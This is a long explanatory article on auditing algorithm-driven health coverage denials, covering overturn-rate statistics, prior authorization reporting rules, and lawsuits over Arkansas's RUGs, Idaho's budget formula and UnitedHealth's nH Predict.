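A random review of the unappealed denials narrows this range. Suppose auditors review 200 of them and find 30 wrong, or 15%. At that rate, about 135 of the 900 were wrong. Adding the 80 reversals gives 215, or 21.5% of all denials. Allowing for sampling error, the true figure is probably between 17% and 26%.

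The assumptions about appeals can also fail. An insurer may reverse a denial because a document arrived late or because the plan is concerned about its quality rating, and it may uphold a denial that was wrong.

According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*, patients or providers appealed 11.5% of denials in 2024, and 80.7% of the appeals succeeded at least in part. On the same assumptions as before, between 9% and 98% of all denials were wrong, which is nearly as wide a range as the hypothetical figures gave.

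Overturn rates can also exaggerate the differences between kinds of care. KFF summarizes two inspector general reports from 2026 on requests for post-acute care in Medicare Advantage. The last column here applies the same calculation to them:

| Type of facility | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Possible share of denials that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% to 77% |
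| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% to 82% |
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% to 99% |

The overturn rate for skilled nursing is more than twice the rate for either of the others, but the lower bounds are close together. Skilled nursing denials were also appealed least often. Perhaps only patients with very strong cases appealed, or perhaps insurers were especially careless in denying skilled nursing. We can't tell which from the appeals data.

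Patients suing UnitedHealth allege that the nH Predict algorithm has a 90% error rate, based on the share of denials reversed on appeal. This figure, the one most often repeated about nH Predict, has the same weakness because it leaves out the denials that patients didn't appeal. If patients appealed 18% of denials, as they did for skilled nursing, a 90% reversal rate would mean that between 16% and 98% of all denials were wrong. There may still be a real problem, since an insurer that loses nearly every appeal should have to explain why. But confirming the 90% figure would require reviewing a random sample of the denials that patients accepted.

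Calling this the algorithm's error rate is also a problem because NH Predict forecasts the length of a stay, while an appeal concerns a decision to refuse care. A forecast could be off by only two days and the denial could still be wrong because the reviewer ignored an infection. Testing the forecast would mean comparing it with the number of days each patient needed, which records of past stays do not show.

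The inspector general's reports show that the share of appealed denials that insurers overturn can be very different from the share of all denials that are wrong. An earlier report found that insurers overturned about 75% of the denials that patients and providers appealed between 2014 and 2016. In the random sample from 2019, 13% of the denied prior authorization requests met Medicare's rules. Insurers reversed every one of those denials that was appealed, but they had approved only about a fifth of the requests that met the rules within three months, so appeals left most of the mistakes uncorrected.

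### What happened to patients after a refusal

Patients whose requests are denied usually differ from those whose requests are approved, so comparing their health directly would be misleading. An auditor can instead compare the patients of strict and lenient reviewers. Suppose a company assigns cases to reviewers at random, and strict reviewers deny 20 of every 100 requests while lenient ones deny 10. If 16 of every 100 patients assigned to strict reviewers return to hospital, compared with 15 of every 100 assigned to lenient ones, the ten additional denials are associated with one additional readmission. If the two groups did equally well on every outcome that matters, including the ability to wash and walk, that would be good evidence for the stricter policy.

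The auditor should also follow patients whose denials the insurer reversed, because the delay itself can do harm. The inspector general's sample included a patient with endometrial cancer who waited five weeks for a CT scan to assess the stage of the disease. In the 2026 reports, an initial denial delayed post-acute care by five to six days on average. Some consequences won't appear in bills, such as a daughter giving up work to look after her father.

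The auditor should compare groups by the wrongful denials found in the random review, because groups may ask for different kinds of care. Checking health with a measure the model did not use also helps, as when Obermeyer and colleagues used laboratory results. The sample should include extra cases from small groups, because with only 20 reviewed cases from one group, a rate of 15% could be off by about 16 percentage points in either direction.

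Two groups can have the same rate of wrongful denials and still fare differently because of the appeals process. For example, English speakers might successfully appeal 20 of every 100 wrongful denials, and other patients only five.

Auditors can survey patients to find out why they didn't appeal. They should ask whether patients understood the notice, knew the deadline, had help and felt well enough to appeal. They should also ask what patients did instead, because some will have accepted the cheaper option willingly, while others paid for the care or went without. KFF cites research in which a quarter of insured adults had trouble understanding terms their insurer used, so a patient who was sent a notice may not have been able to act on it. Those who suffered most may have died or be too ill to reply, so relatives need to be able to answer for them.

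### What insurers had to publish in 2026

A 2024 federal regulation required many insurers to post their prior authorization figures for 2025 by March 31, 2026. KFF collected the figures from 14 large insurers with about 71 million members in three markets: Medicare Advantage, private plans that manage Medicaid, and Affordable Care Act plans sold on the federal marketplace. The figures exclude prescription drugs.

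| | Medicare Advantage | Medicaid managed care | Federal marketplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard requests denied | 12% | 14% | 18% |
| Range across insurers | 5% to 17% | 2% to 23% | 3% to 25% |
| Urgent requests denied | 10% | 12% | 16% |
| Appealed standard denials reversed | 67% | 47% | 43% |
| Range across insurers | 40% to over 90% | 22% to 81% | 16% to 54% |

The median standard request took about a day, which is somewhat reassuring, but the median doesn't show how long the slowest requests took.

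Of the three markets, Medicare Advantage has the highest overturn rate and the lowest denial rate. Its overturn rate may be high partly because only its plans face automatic independent review when they uphold a denial. The lower overturn rates in the other two markets might therefore mean that plans there correct fewer mistakes, not that they make fewer.

Insurers had to report percentages but not the underlying counts, which can make a burdensome insurer look generous. Suppose one insurer requires approval for so many services that it receives 1,000 requests and denies 50, while another receives 250 and also denies 50. The first insurer's denial rate is 5% and the second's is 20%, even though the first issued just as many denials and put 750 more requests through the process. In earlier Medicare Advantage data, KFF found that insurers with more requests denied a smaller share of them, so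 denials per member were similar across insurers with different denial rates.

When an insurer exempts reliable doctors from review, its denial rate goes up even though care has become easier to get, because those doctors' requests, which were usually approved, are no longer counted.

The averages also combine all kinds of care. A patient choosing a plan would see an overall denial rate of around 12% and couldn't tell from it that insurers refuse more than half of requests for inpatient rehabilitation. The figures don't include the reasons for denials or the number of appeals, so a report that 0% of appeals succeeded could mean that nobody appealed. Some marketplace insurers gave only a national average. KFF's *Insurers’ Prior Authorization Data Offers Little Insight Into What Gets Approved* adds that insurers didn't publish the numbers in a consistent place on their websites.

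Some of this reporting should improve. In July 2026 CMS told insurers that it expects counts in the next reports, though it still does not require them. A proposed rule would require counts and add the number of requests that remain denied after appeal, but it would not require a breakdown by type of service. A bill in Congress would make Medicare Advantage plans report how many requests they approved or denied using technology such as AI. These figures would help an auditor decide where to start, but they would not replace a random review. Employers that pay their workers' claims themselves publish nothing comparable, although they cover most workers who have insurance through a job.

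### Getting access to the system

Hospitals have had a federal right to some of the information an audit needs. Since January 2025, developers of certified health record software have had to supply 31 facts about each predictive tool they offer, including who built and funded it, what data it was trained on, how well it performs and its known risks. National Law Review reports that more than 96% of hospitals use certified software.

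C&M Health Law's *Taking a Closer Look at ONC's AI Transparency Regulations* (2024) explains that the rule does not cover another company's tool, even when the tool's predictions appear inside the health record. The rule also wasn't written for the software insurers use to review requests, so it would not have helped anyone audit nH Predict.

In October 2026, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which wrote the rule, finalized its proposal to remove these requirements. GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services* gives the effective date as December 28, 2026. Until then, developers still have to provide the information, and a hospital would be wise to save a copy. Developers will also no longer have to manage the risks of their predictive tools, or keep that work up to date, as a condition of certification (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory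 Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*).

ONC's reasons were that clinicians rarely opened the information while treating patients, that compliance discouraged investment, and that other federal rules deal with the safety of algorithms. The health department expects the whole package, which also drops many unrelated requirements, to save $1.55 billion.

Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports that a large majority of public comments opposed the removal. Some commenters pointed out that the main readers were the hospital staff who buy and oversee software, not doctors at the bedside. This is a strong objection to ONC's first reason, since an auditor may need a document that a doctor never opens. Many of these tools also fall outside Food and Drug Administration review, which leaves the nondiscrimination rule, and it focuses on inputs such as race and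 age. Nonalgorithmic recommends that hospitals write the 31 items into their purchase contracts and ask for them again with every update. A large hospital system can probably insist on this, but a small rural hospital may have to accept the vendor's standard terms.

Vendors may also refuse access by claiming that their models are trade secrets. Their concern is legitimate, because a competitor could copy a formula that was expensive to develop, and a dishonest provider could learn how to word a request so that the software approves it. But most of an audit doesn't require the formula. Researchers at the University of Michigan needed only the scores and their own patients' records to find that Epic's sepsis alerts missed two-thirds of cases.

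An auditor needs the system's target, the history of its cutoffs, the payment terms and the targets set for staff, and can sign a confidentiality agreement before seeing them. The published report could give the error rates and describe the incentives without revealing the formula. When the customer is a government agency, it can publish its own checks. In June 2026, 31 House Democrats asked CMS when it would release its audits of WISeR's vendors, along with counts of denials and appeals, according to Healthcare Dive.

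### Are the coverage rules themselves right?

A reasonable objection is that an audit can confirm that an insurer followed the coverage rules without showing that the rules are good. An insurer could pass even if it refused useful care, as long as the rules exclude that care. It could also fail for refusing useless care that the rules cover.

In the inspector general's sample, several insurers refused an MRI or CT scan because the patient had not had an X-ray first, which Medicare does not generally require. The physicians considered this a mistake for a 69-year-old whose hand was still weak five months after a fall, because an X-ray may not show damaged ligaments. Requiring an X-ray first could still be sensible as a general policy. Suppose an X-ray costs $50, an MRI costs $350, and an X-ray settles the diagnosis for 600 of 1,000 patients. Giving everyone an MRI costs $350,000. Starting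 with X-rays costs $190,000, but 400 people wait longer for the scan they need. Auditors who only check denials against the coverage rules cannot determine whether saving $160,000 is worth that wait.

The rules were also unclear, so the inspector general could not say whether CMS would consider every denial in the 13% improper. CMS officials had told the inspector general that insurers could add their own criteria if these were based on evidence and did not contradict Medicare's. Since 2024, Medicare Advantage plans have had clearer instructions to follow Medicare's criteria, so reviewers might classify some of those cases differently today.

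Auditors can address much of the objection by checking whether each denied request met the written rules and whether independent doctors think the care would have helped.

| | Doctors think the care would have helped | Doctors think it would not |
|---|---|---|
| Request met the rules | The insurer made a mistake | The rule may be too generous |
| Request did not meet the rules | The rule may be too strict | The denial was right |

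The insurer should answer for the mistakes, and cases where doctors disagree with the rules should go to whoever writes the rules. Following patients afterwards is also useful, because doctors can be wrong about what would have helped. How much a given benefit is worth paying for is a value judgment, which the auditor should leave to a body that can defend its answer in public.

Massachusetts has used data from reviews to change its rules. In 2025 the state made insurers submit detailed prior authorization figures for each type of service, including the counts that federal reports leave out. According to KFF, it then banned prior authorization for a range of in-network services. These included physical therapy and, for people with cancer, radiology, where insurers had been reviewing many requests and approving most of them.

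## What lawsuits have revealed and decided

A judge can order a company to hand over its cutoff history and staff targets, which an auditor can only request. To get that order, plaintiffs have to identify a law or a promise that somebody broke, and building a system that puts savings ahead of care isn't illegal in itself. The legal ground they choose largely determines which parts of the system the court will examine.

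Some of the most informative cases concern Medicaid home care, in which a state pays aides to help disabled people wash, dress, eat and get out of bed. Dow (2026), a writer with cerebral palsy who has lived in her own apartment for six years, says that being able to choose what she eats and when she rests is the difference between living and merely being looked after. Home care is usually cheaper for the state than a nursing home, but the number of people who need it is growing and funding is limited.

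### Arkansas replaces nurses with tiers

According to Midpage, a legal research service, state nurses in Arkansas allocated this help for about 17 years by assessing each person and using their own judgment to set the weekly hours, commonly up to 56. In January 2016 the state merged two programs into one called ARChoices and began using an algorithm called Resource Utilization Groups, or RUGs. According to the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information*, the federal government had approved the merged program on the understanding that the state would use an objective tool to allocate hours. That was a reasonable aim, since two nurses may give the same person different hours.

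An assessor asked about a person's abilities and health problems, such as whether they needed help with eating or using the bathroom. The algorithm used the answers to put the person in a tier, and each tier came with a fixed number of hours that the nurse could not change. Suppose the tiers provided 20, 30 and 40 hours. Someone who needed 37 hours would get either 30 or 40, and which one might depend on a single answer, whereas a nurse could have assigned 37.

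Almost half of the people in ARChoices lost hours after the switch. Those who sued said their hours fell by 43% on average, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood (Majority)*. A cut of that size would reduce eight hours of help a day to about four and a half. The plaintiffs described going without food, sitting in soiled clothes and missing treatments. *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care* (Lecher, 2018) describes the case of Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, uses a wheelchair and has stiffened hands. The 2016 reassessment cut her hours in half, although her needs had not changed.

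The news outlet The Markup (2020) reports that the lawsuit exposed a mistake by the vendor that implemented the tool. The vendor had failed to account properly for diabetes and cerebral palsy, which lowered the hours of hundreds of people. Large cuts alone wouldn't have proved the formula wrong, because the nurses might have been too generous. Before the lawsuit, the people affected had little chance of challenging the result.

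### Why Arkansas lost

The state lost on procedural grounds, not because of that mistake or the depth of the cuts. Arkansas law requires an agency to tell the public about a new rule before adopting it, and the department's notice about ARChoices had not mentioned the new way of assigning hours. In 2017 the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order protecting the people who had sued. It agreed that they were likely to win their claim about the notice, and that money could not make up for the harm they faced in the meantime.

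In May 2018 Judge Wendell Griffen barred the Arkansas Department of Human Services from using RUGs for anyone until it adopted the rule properly. The department issued an emergency rule, which a legislative committee approved the same week, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018). Griffen held the department in contempt, but the newspaper later reported that the state Supreme Court had overturned that order. The department then adopted a new rule with proper notice, and Griffen's court lifted the ban. In 2019 the Supreme Court dismissed the department's appeal because nothing was left to decide, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019).

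The legal test concerned the notice the state gave when it adopted the formula, not whether the formula was accurate or generous. Even a harsh formula would have passed with better notice. The case still helped the plaintiffs considerably by keeping their hours in place while it lasted and exposing an error that the state and its vendor had missed.

In January 2019 Arkansas switched to another system, ARIA, which again sorted people into tiers. Nurses from Optum, a UnitedHealth subsidiary, asked the questions. In *Elder v. Gillespie* (2022), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit considered the claims of three people who had been getting 30 to 33 hours of care a week. ARIA reduced the hours of two and ended the third's care. Federal rules say that a state must give at least ten days' notice of a cut and, if the person appeals in time, continue the care until after a hearing. The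 plaintiffs alleged that the state had programmed its computers to make the cut by the tenth day regardless of any appeal. All three went without services for two to three months. The state said this had been a mistake.

The appeals court let the case go ahead. *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account from the plaintiffs' side, says that people who sue a state over lost benefits normally cannot recover money from it, but these plaintiffs had also sued individual officials. It reports that the state settled for almost $500,000 and agreed to fix its appeals process and explain cuts better.

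In August 2025 the same appeals court rejected a similar claim from a Nebraska woman who said that the notice ending her Medicaid cover was inadequate. ElderLawAnswers' *State Medicaid Officials Immune from Federal Claim* explains that the state's immunity blocked her suit because she had not alleged a continuing violation. The Arkansas plaintiffs had avoided this problem because the state reassessed them every year and could repeat its mistake. A patient who loses benefits once, through a bad notice, may have a weaker case than one who faces the same algorithm every year.

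### Idaho's budget formula

Idaho's program for adults with developmental disabilities gave each person an annual budget. An assessor scored the person's needs, and software calculated the budget from the scores. The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) describes the calculation for one woman. The calculation started at $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation, for a total of $30,167.94 before further adjustments. She had to plan her care within the final budget.

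When people's budgets fell, the notices did not explain why. The state called its formula a trade secret, according to *K.W. v. Armstrong*, an account by the ACLU of Idaho, the civil liberties group that represents the plaintiffs. The lawsuit began in 2012 and grew to cover everyone in the program, about 3,600 people.

Once the plaintiffs could examine the formula, its data turned out to be poor. The state had started with 3,512 records from 2009 and 2010 and thrown out about 1,300 that were plainly wrong. Of the rest, 643 had Medicaid numbers that matched nobody in the state's systems, and others were incomplete or unbelievable, including one that listed a $24 million budget for one person. That left 733 records the software could use, about a fifth of the original number. One region was substantially underrepresented, apparently because it had changed how it kept its records.

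The state argued that 733 records were enough for a statistically valid model. That may be true if the missing records resembled the others, but the regional gap suggests they did not. Chief Judge Lynn Winmill also reasoned that so many known errors pointed to unknown ones. The state's own staff estimated that the formula gave 10% to 15% of people too little, which would be 360 to 540 people.

The state also pointed out that the average participant spent less than their budget. Winmill replied that little can be inferred about individuals from an average. Suppose 90 people each have $2,000 more than they need and ten each have $10,000 less. The average is a surplus of $800 per person, even though ten people cannot pay for all the care they need.

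Staff used to reconsider the formula's figure, and 62% of budgets went up after they did. The state then abolished this step. The 62% shows that human review often corrected the formula, although, like an overturn rate, it is not an error rate.

The state had also failed to update the formula each year, though it knew it should, or to check how many people received too little. A program manager testified that the state had meant to test the formula regularly but had stopped on legal advice once the lawsuit that exposed the errors began.

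### What due process required in Idaho

The US Constitution bars a state from taking away someone's property without due process of law, and courts treat Medicaid benefits that a person already receives as property. To decide how much process is due, judges weigh three things:

- how much the person stands to lose
- how likely the existing procedure is to make a mistake, and how much an extra safeguard would help
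- what the safeguard would cost the government

Under the test, the judge therefore considers the cost of avoiding mistakes, but not whether the care is worth its price.

Winmill applied this test in March 2016 and found several violations. Appeals depended on whether a person needed more money for "health and safety", a term nobody had defined in writing, and the state didn't tell people why it had turned them down. Almost 39% of participants had no legal guardian, and the state paid nobody specifically to help with appeals. A service coordinator testified that most of her clients could not read the notice.

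The state also refused to let people use the scoring booklet at their hearings, because the publisher said copying would cost it money and let people prepare their answers. Yet a few points in the booklet could change a budget by thousands of dollars. Winmill decided the risk of uncorrected errors outweighed the harm to the publisher. The state could limit that harm by sharing only the relevant pages under a confidentiality order.

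He went further than the Arkansas courts by ruling on the formula itself. He wrote that it was so unreliable that it "arbitrarily deprives participants of their property rights". He ordered the state to improve the formula and test it regularly, but said he was not demanding perfection.

The judge refused to decide how much Idaho should spend. The plaintiffs had asked him to rule that any cut in necessary services for budget reasons would violate federal disability law by putting them at serious risk of ending up in an institution. He answered that this would in effect make Idaho ignore its budget, and that no court had gone so far. He said the risk from a particular cut would depend on the person and the alternatives available. He also dismissed a claim that the program discriminated on its face by limiting these participants' budgets, because "no state entitlement comes without budgetary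 limitations".

### Ten years after the Idaho settlement

The parties settled in 2016. The state agreed to develop a new system, write a definition of health and safety, and let people copy their full assessments, according to National Law Review's *Settlement Expands Developmental Disabilities Benefits in Idaho*. The formula became open to public inspection. The Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *About the KW Lawsuit* says the state will also train and pay people to help with appeals.

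Idaho missed a deadline for the new system in 2020 and a final one in 2022, according to the ACLU of Idaho's *Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool*. Part of the delay arose because Idaho wanted to use a different assessment whose publisher barred Medicaid recipients from seeing the manual. In 2023 a magistrate judge ruled that keeping the manual from people throughout the process, including their appeals, "defies logic", as the ACLU of Idaho (2023) reports. In 2024 the court appointed a special master, an outside expert who helps the parties carry out the settlement. As of November 2025, the new system was still not in place.

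In the meantime, each person keeps the highest budget they have received since July 2011. This protects people from a formula that a court found arbitrary, but it also prevents the state from moving money from someone who now needs less help to someone who needs more. People can ask for an increase on health and safety grounds, but the formula no longer controls costs. A state that wants to remain able to limit spending has good reason to test its formula before anyone sues.

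### The promise in UnitedHealth's plan documents

UnitedHealth is a private company, so the patients suing it over nH Predict could not rely on due process as the Idaho plaintiffs did. Gene Lokken, the lead plaintiff, was a 91-year-old from Wisconsin who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. Potter (2026) writes in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* that UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation. Lokken's family then paid for nearly a year of care, until he died. The suit, filed in Minnesota in November 2023, seeks to represent patients nationwide.

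Judge John Tunheim dismissed several of the state-law claims because federal law overrides, or preempts, most state regulation of Medicare Advantage. He allowed claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith implied in contracts to proceed. UnitedHealthcare's plan documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions, so a court would not need to interpret Medicare's rules to decide whether the company had kept its word. Tunheim later made clear that the contract claims cover only breaches of those documents.

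This means the plaintiffs need to prove that nH Predict in effect decided claims, whether or not its forecasts were accurate. If doctors really did decide each case for themselves, UnitedHealth might have kept its promise even if the forecasts were poor. UnitedHealth says that doctors decide and that nH Predict is only a tool for planning care. The court refused the company's request to settle that question for the named patients before allowing wider discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over evidence.

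### The order of March 9, 2026

Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins set out what UnitedHealth must hand over in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026):

| Subject | UnitedHealth must produce | It need not produce |
|---|---|---|
| nH Predict | How it works, its development goals and expected benefits, whether the company designed it to replace doctors' decisions, and who built it | Source code, data, rules and the medical guidelines behind it |
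| Purchase of naviHealth | Documents about buying it to handle post-acute claims, and the projected savings on those claims | The overall value, revenue and profits of UnitedHealth's businesses |
| Staff incentives | Evaluations, pay and discipline of care coordinators and medical directors who make post-acute recommendations, from November 2017 | Disciplinary records of all other naviHealth employees |
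| Oversight | The AI Review Board's records on nH Predict, its members' names, and documents from government investigations of AI in post-acute claims | Internal investigations of other algorithms |
| Individual decisions | Names and contact details of staff involved in ending cover for 300 patients | The same details for every patient in the proposed class |

The documents in the left-hand column cover most of what an auditor would want to know about the system's objective. Projected savings and performance evaluations would show what the company expected to gain from the purchase and what it rewarded. UnitedHealth had argued that seeking profit is normal business and cannot prove bad faith. Elkins agreed that company-wide profits were irrelevant but considered savings on these claims directly relevant.

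UnitedHealth also wanted to withhold everything from before July 2019, when it says it began using nH Predict. Elkins ordered it to produce many documents from January 2017 onward, because the plaintiffs need to compare the company's practices before and after adoption. *AI in insurance coverage decisions* (Chipman and Graham, 2026) attributes the broad discovery to the claim at issue, which is about whether the insurer kept its promises.

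The same reasoning explains what she left out. The source code would matter if the question were whether nH Predict predicted well, but the contract has no terms about that. The plaintiffs can probably do without the code, since staff targets and emails are better evidence of who made the decisions. But without the data and rules, they will struggle to show whether the forecasts matched what patients needed.

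According to the order, UnitedHealth gave sworn evidence that naviHealth does not use nH Predict for inpatient rehabilitation or long-term hospitals, and the plaintiffs offered nothing to contradict this. NaviHealth's high denial rates for those facilities must then have some other cause.

According to *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*, an analysis by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, the discovery documents will not be publicly available, although the case may still produce some insights. If the case settles before trial, the public could miss most of what the documents contain.

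### Where the case stands, and what a broken promise costs

Nearly three years after the suit began, the court had not decided whether nH Predict determined coverage. In May 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota gave UnitedHealth more time to produce the documents. On September 1 it moved the deadline for the plaintiffs' expert evidence to October 14 (*Estate of Gene B. Lokken et al. v. UnitedHealth Group Inc*, 2026). The next major decision after that evidence is whether the plaintiffs can represent a class.

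UnitedHealth also won permission at the September hearing to add a potentially important defense. In their *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), the plaintiffs say that one way to measure their loss is by the premium, because members paid for a plan in which clinicians would review claims and received a less valuable one. If they are right, even a patient whose denial was medically correct lost money, and the court can estimate the loss without reviewing thousands of medical records.

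In its defense, UnitedHealth cites the filed-rate doctrine, which generally prevents courts from awarding damages on the basis that a regulator-approved price should have been lower. Medicare Advantage insurers submit their bids to CMS. The plaintiffs cite an earlier case in which the doctrine did not apply because the company had not told the regulator about the disputed practice, so they would want to know what UnitedHealth told CMS about nH Predict. If the defense succeeds, the plaintiffs could still claim for harm caused by the alleged breach of the plan's terms, but that may require reviewing each patient's case separately.

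Neither measure of damages depends on how long a patient should have stayed in a nursing home or how much a day of recovery is worth. UnitedHealth could lose the case and keep using the same forecast, as long as its doctors actually make the coverage decisions.

### Humana, Cigna and the duty of loyalty

Humana also used naviHealth and, according to Potter, faces a class action on nearly identical facts, *Barrows v. Humana*. In *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, patients are suing over PxDx, the system that reportedly let Cigna's doctors sign denials in batches. Potter writes that both insurers were still defending these suits in late September 2026.

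The Cigna case raises a separate issue for employer plans, which provide most private health cover in the United States. A federal law, ERISA, governs these plans and makes anyone with discretion over claims a fiduciary, who must act solely in the interest of the plan's members. A member who is refused a benefit can sue for it and can also argue that the administrator was disloyal. The disloyalty argument could bring a court closer to examining the system's objective than a contract claim does, because it makes the administrator's motives and conflicts of interest relevant.

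Saving money would not be suspect in itself, because a fiduciary owes loyalty to all the members, and refusing useless tests protects the fund that pays for everyone's care. Courts also usually defer to an administrator's reading of the plan if the plan gives it discretion, although a financial conflict counts against the administrator. The hard question is who keeps the savings. If an employer pays its workers' claims itself, it keeps the money that a denial saves, while an insurer that bears the risk keeps that money as revenue.

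Because taxpayers fund Medicare Advantage, they too have a claim on the insurer's loyalty. The American Council on Science and Health's *The AIgorithm That Said No* asks whether UnitedHealthcare might fulfill a duty to them by controlling waste, and argues that containing costs is compatible with paying for necessary care. But it would consider it bad faith for a company to set a model to deny too much because it knows that most patients won't appeal. To prove that, a plaintiff would need evidence of what the company knew when it chose the setting, such as the documents that Elkins ordered.

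### What each legal ground lets a court examine

*How Automated Benefits Determinations Violate Disabled People’s Constitutional Due Process Rights* (2021), by the disability rights organization DREDF, identifies three main arguments against benefit algorithms: they deny people due process, they were adopted without the required rulemaking, and they violate disabled people's right to live in the community. Plaintiffs in the insurance cases make further arguments based on contract and fiduciary duty.

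| Ground | What the court asks | What it can examine | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rulemaking notice | Did the agency tell the public before adopting the rule? | The published notice and the record of comments | The agency can adopt the same rule again, properly |
| Due process | Can people understand and contest the decision, and is the method arbitrary? | Notices, appeals, the formula, its data and its errors | Binds governments; doesn't set the budget |
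| Contract | Did the insurer decide claims the way it promised? | Plan documents, actual practice, staff incentives | Depends on the wording of the promise |
| Fiduciary duty | Did the administrator act for the members? | Motives, conflicts of interest, who keeps the savings | Loyalty to all members can justify refusing one |
| Disability discrimination | Does the cut put this person at serious risk of an institution? | The person's needs and the alternatives | Often needs a separate inquiry for each person |

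A due process claim is the best way for a patient to learn a formula's error rate, but learning about a manager's bonus requires a contract or fiduciary claim. A challenge to rulemaking notice reveals the least about how a system works, yet in Arkansas it stopped the system for everybody because the plaintiffs did not have to prove that any allocation was wrong.

An insurer might avoid future contract claims by deleting its promise of clinician review from next year's documents. In Medicare Advantage, federal rules would still require a qualified clinician to review denials based on medical necessity, but patients might lose their own means of enforcing that requirement and have to rely on CMS.

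### Should courts judge the trade-off itself?

The Arkansas, Idaho and UnitedHealth cases suggest that courts enforce promises and procedures but rarely decide how much care may be given up for a given saving. Disability law is the main exception, because courts can use it to order a state to pay for particular care. A federal appeals court recently upheld a preliminary order that made Indiana pay two mothers to look after their disabled children at home until the state found nurses. Even there, the judges were applying Congress's earlier choice to favor care at home over care in institutions.

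Winmill's ruling on the Idaho formula is also a partial exception. He said the formula was badly explained and also wrong about need, since it gave up to 15% of people too little. But he judged it against the state's own aim of giving people adequate budgets, and did not ask whether that aim was generous enough.

There is a good argument that judges should stop at this point. A court hears from the people in the case, but its decision usually affects other people too. If Winmill had awarded each of the 16 named Idaho plaintiffs another $20,000 a year, the $320,000 would have come from other public services or from taxpayers, who had no lawyer in the case. Legislators can compare home care with schools and hospitals, and voters can vote them out. Judges in different states would also put different prices on an hour of help, and patients could not know in advance which price applied to them.

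Critics can reply that people who need help to eat and wash have little political power, and that a state can follow every procedure and still cut their care to a dangerous level. Procedure is also slow, and an 80-year-old who loses nursing care cannot wait ten years for a new formula. These are stronger reasons for courts to act quickly to keep care in place during a case, as they did in Arkansas and Idaho, than for letting a judge set the budget. A judge who could raise the budget could also decide it was too high.

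The argument for restraint is less convincing for private insurers. Congress decided to pay Medicare Advantage plans a fixed amount, and CMS makes rules about how they may save, but neither approved naviHealth's target for staff to keep nursing-home stays within 1% of a prediction. A court that declines to examine that target is therefore not deferring to elected officials. Jennifer Oliva, a law professor at Indiana University, wants regulators to require safety checks before insurers use software to approve, deny or shorten care, according to The Regulatory Review's *When Algorithms Decide Who Gets Health Care*. A regulator could set an acceptable rate of wrongful denials in advance, which a judge hearing one contract dispute cannot do.

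The Arkansas ruling is less of a technicality than it looks, because judicial restraint also depends on procedure. Judges can reasonably leave a trade-off to elected officials if the public had a chance to object to it. When Arkansas first adopted its algorithm, the official notice did not mention the new formula, so people who relied on home care could not tell their legislators how it would affect them.
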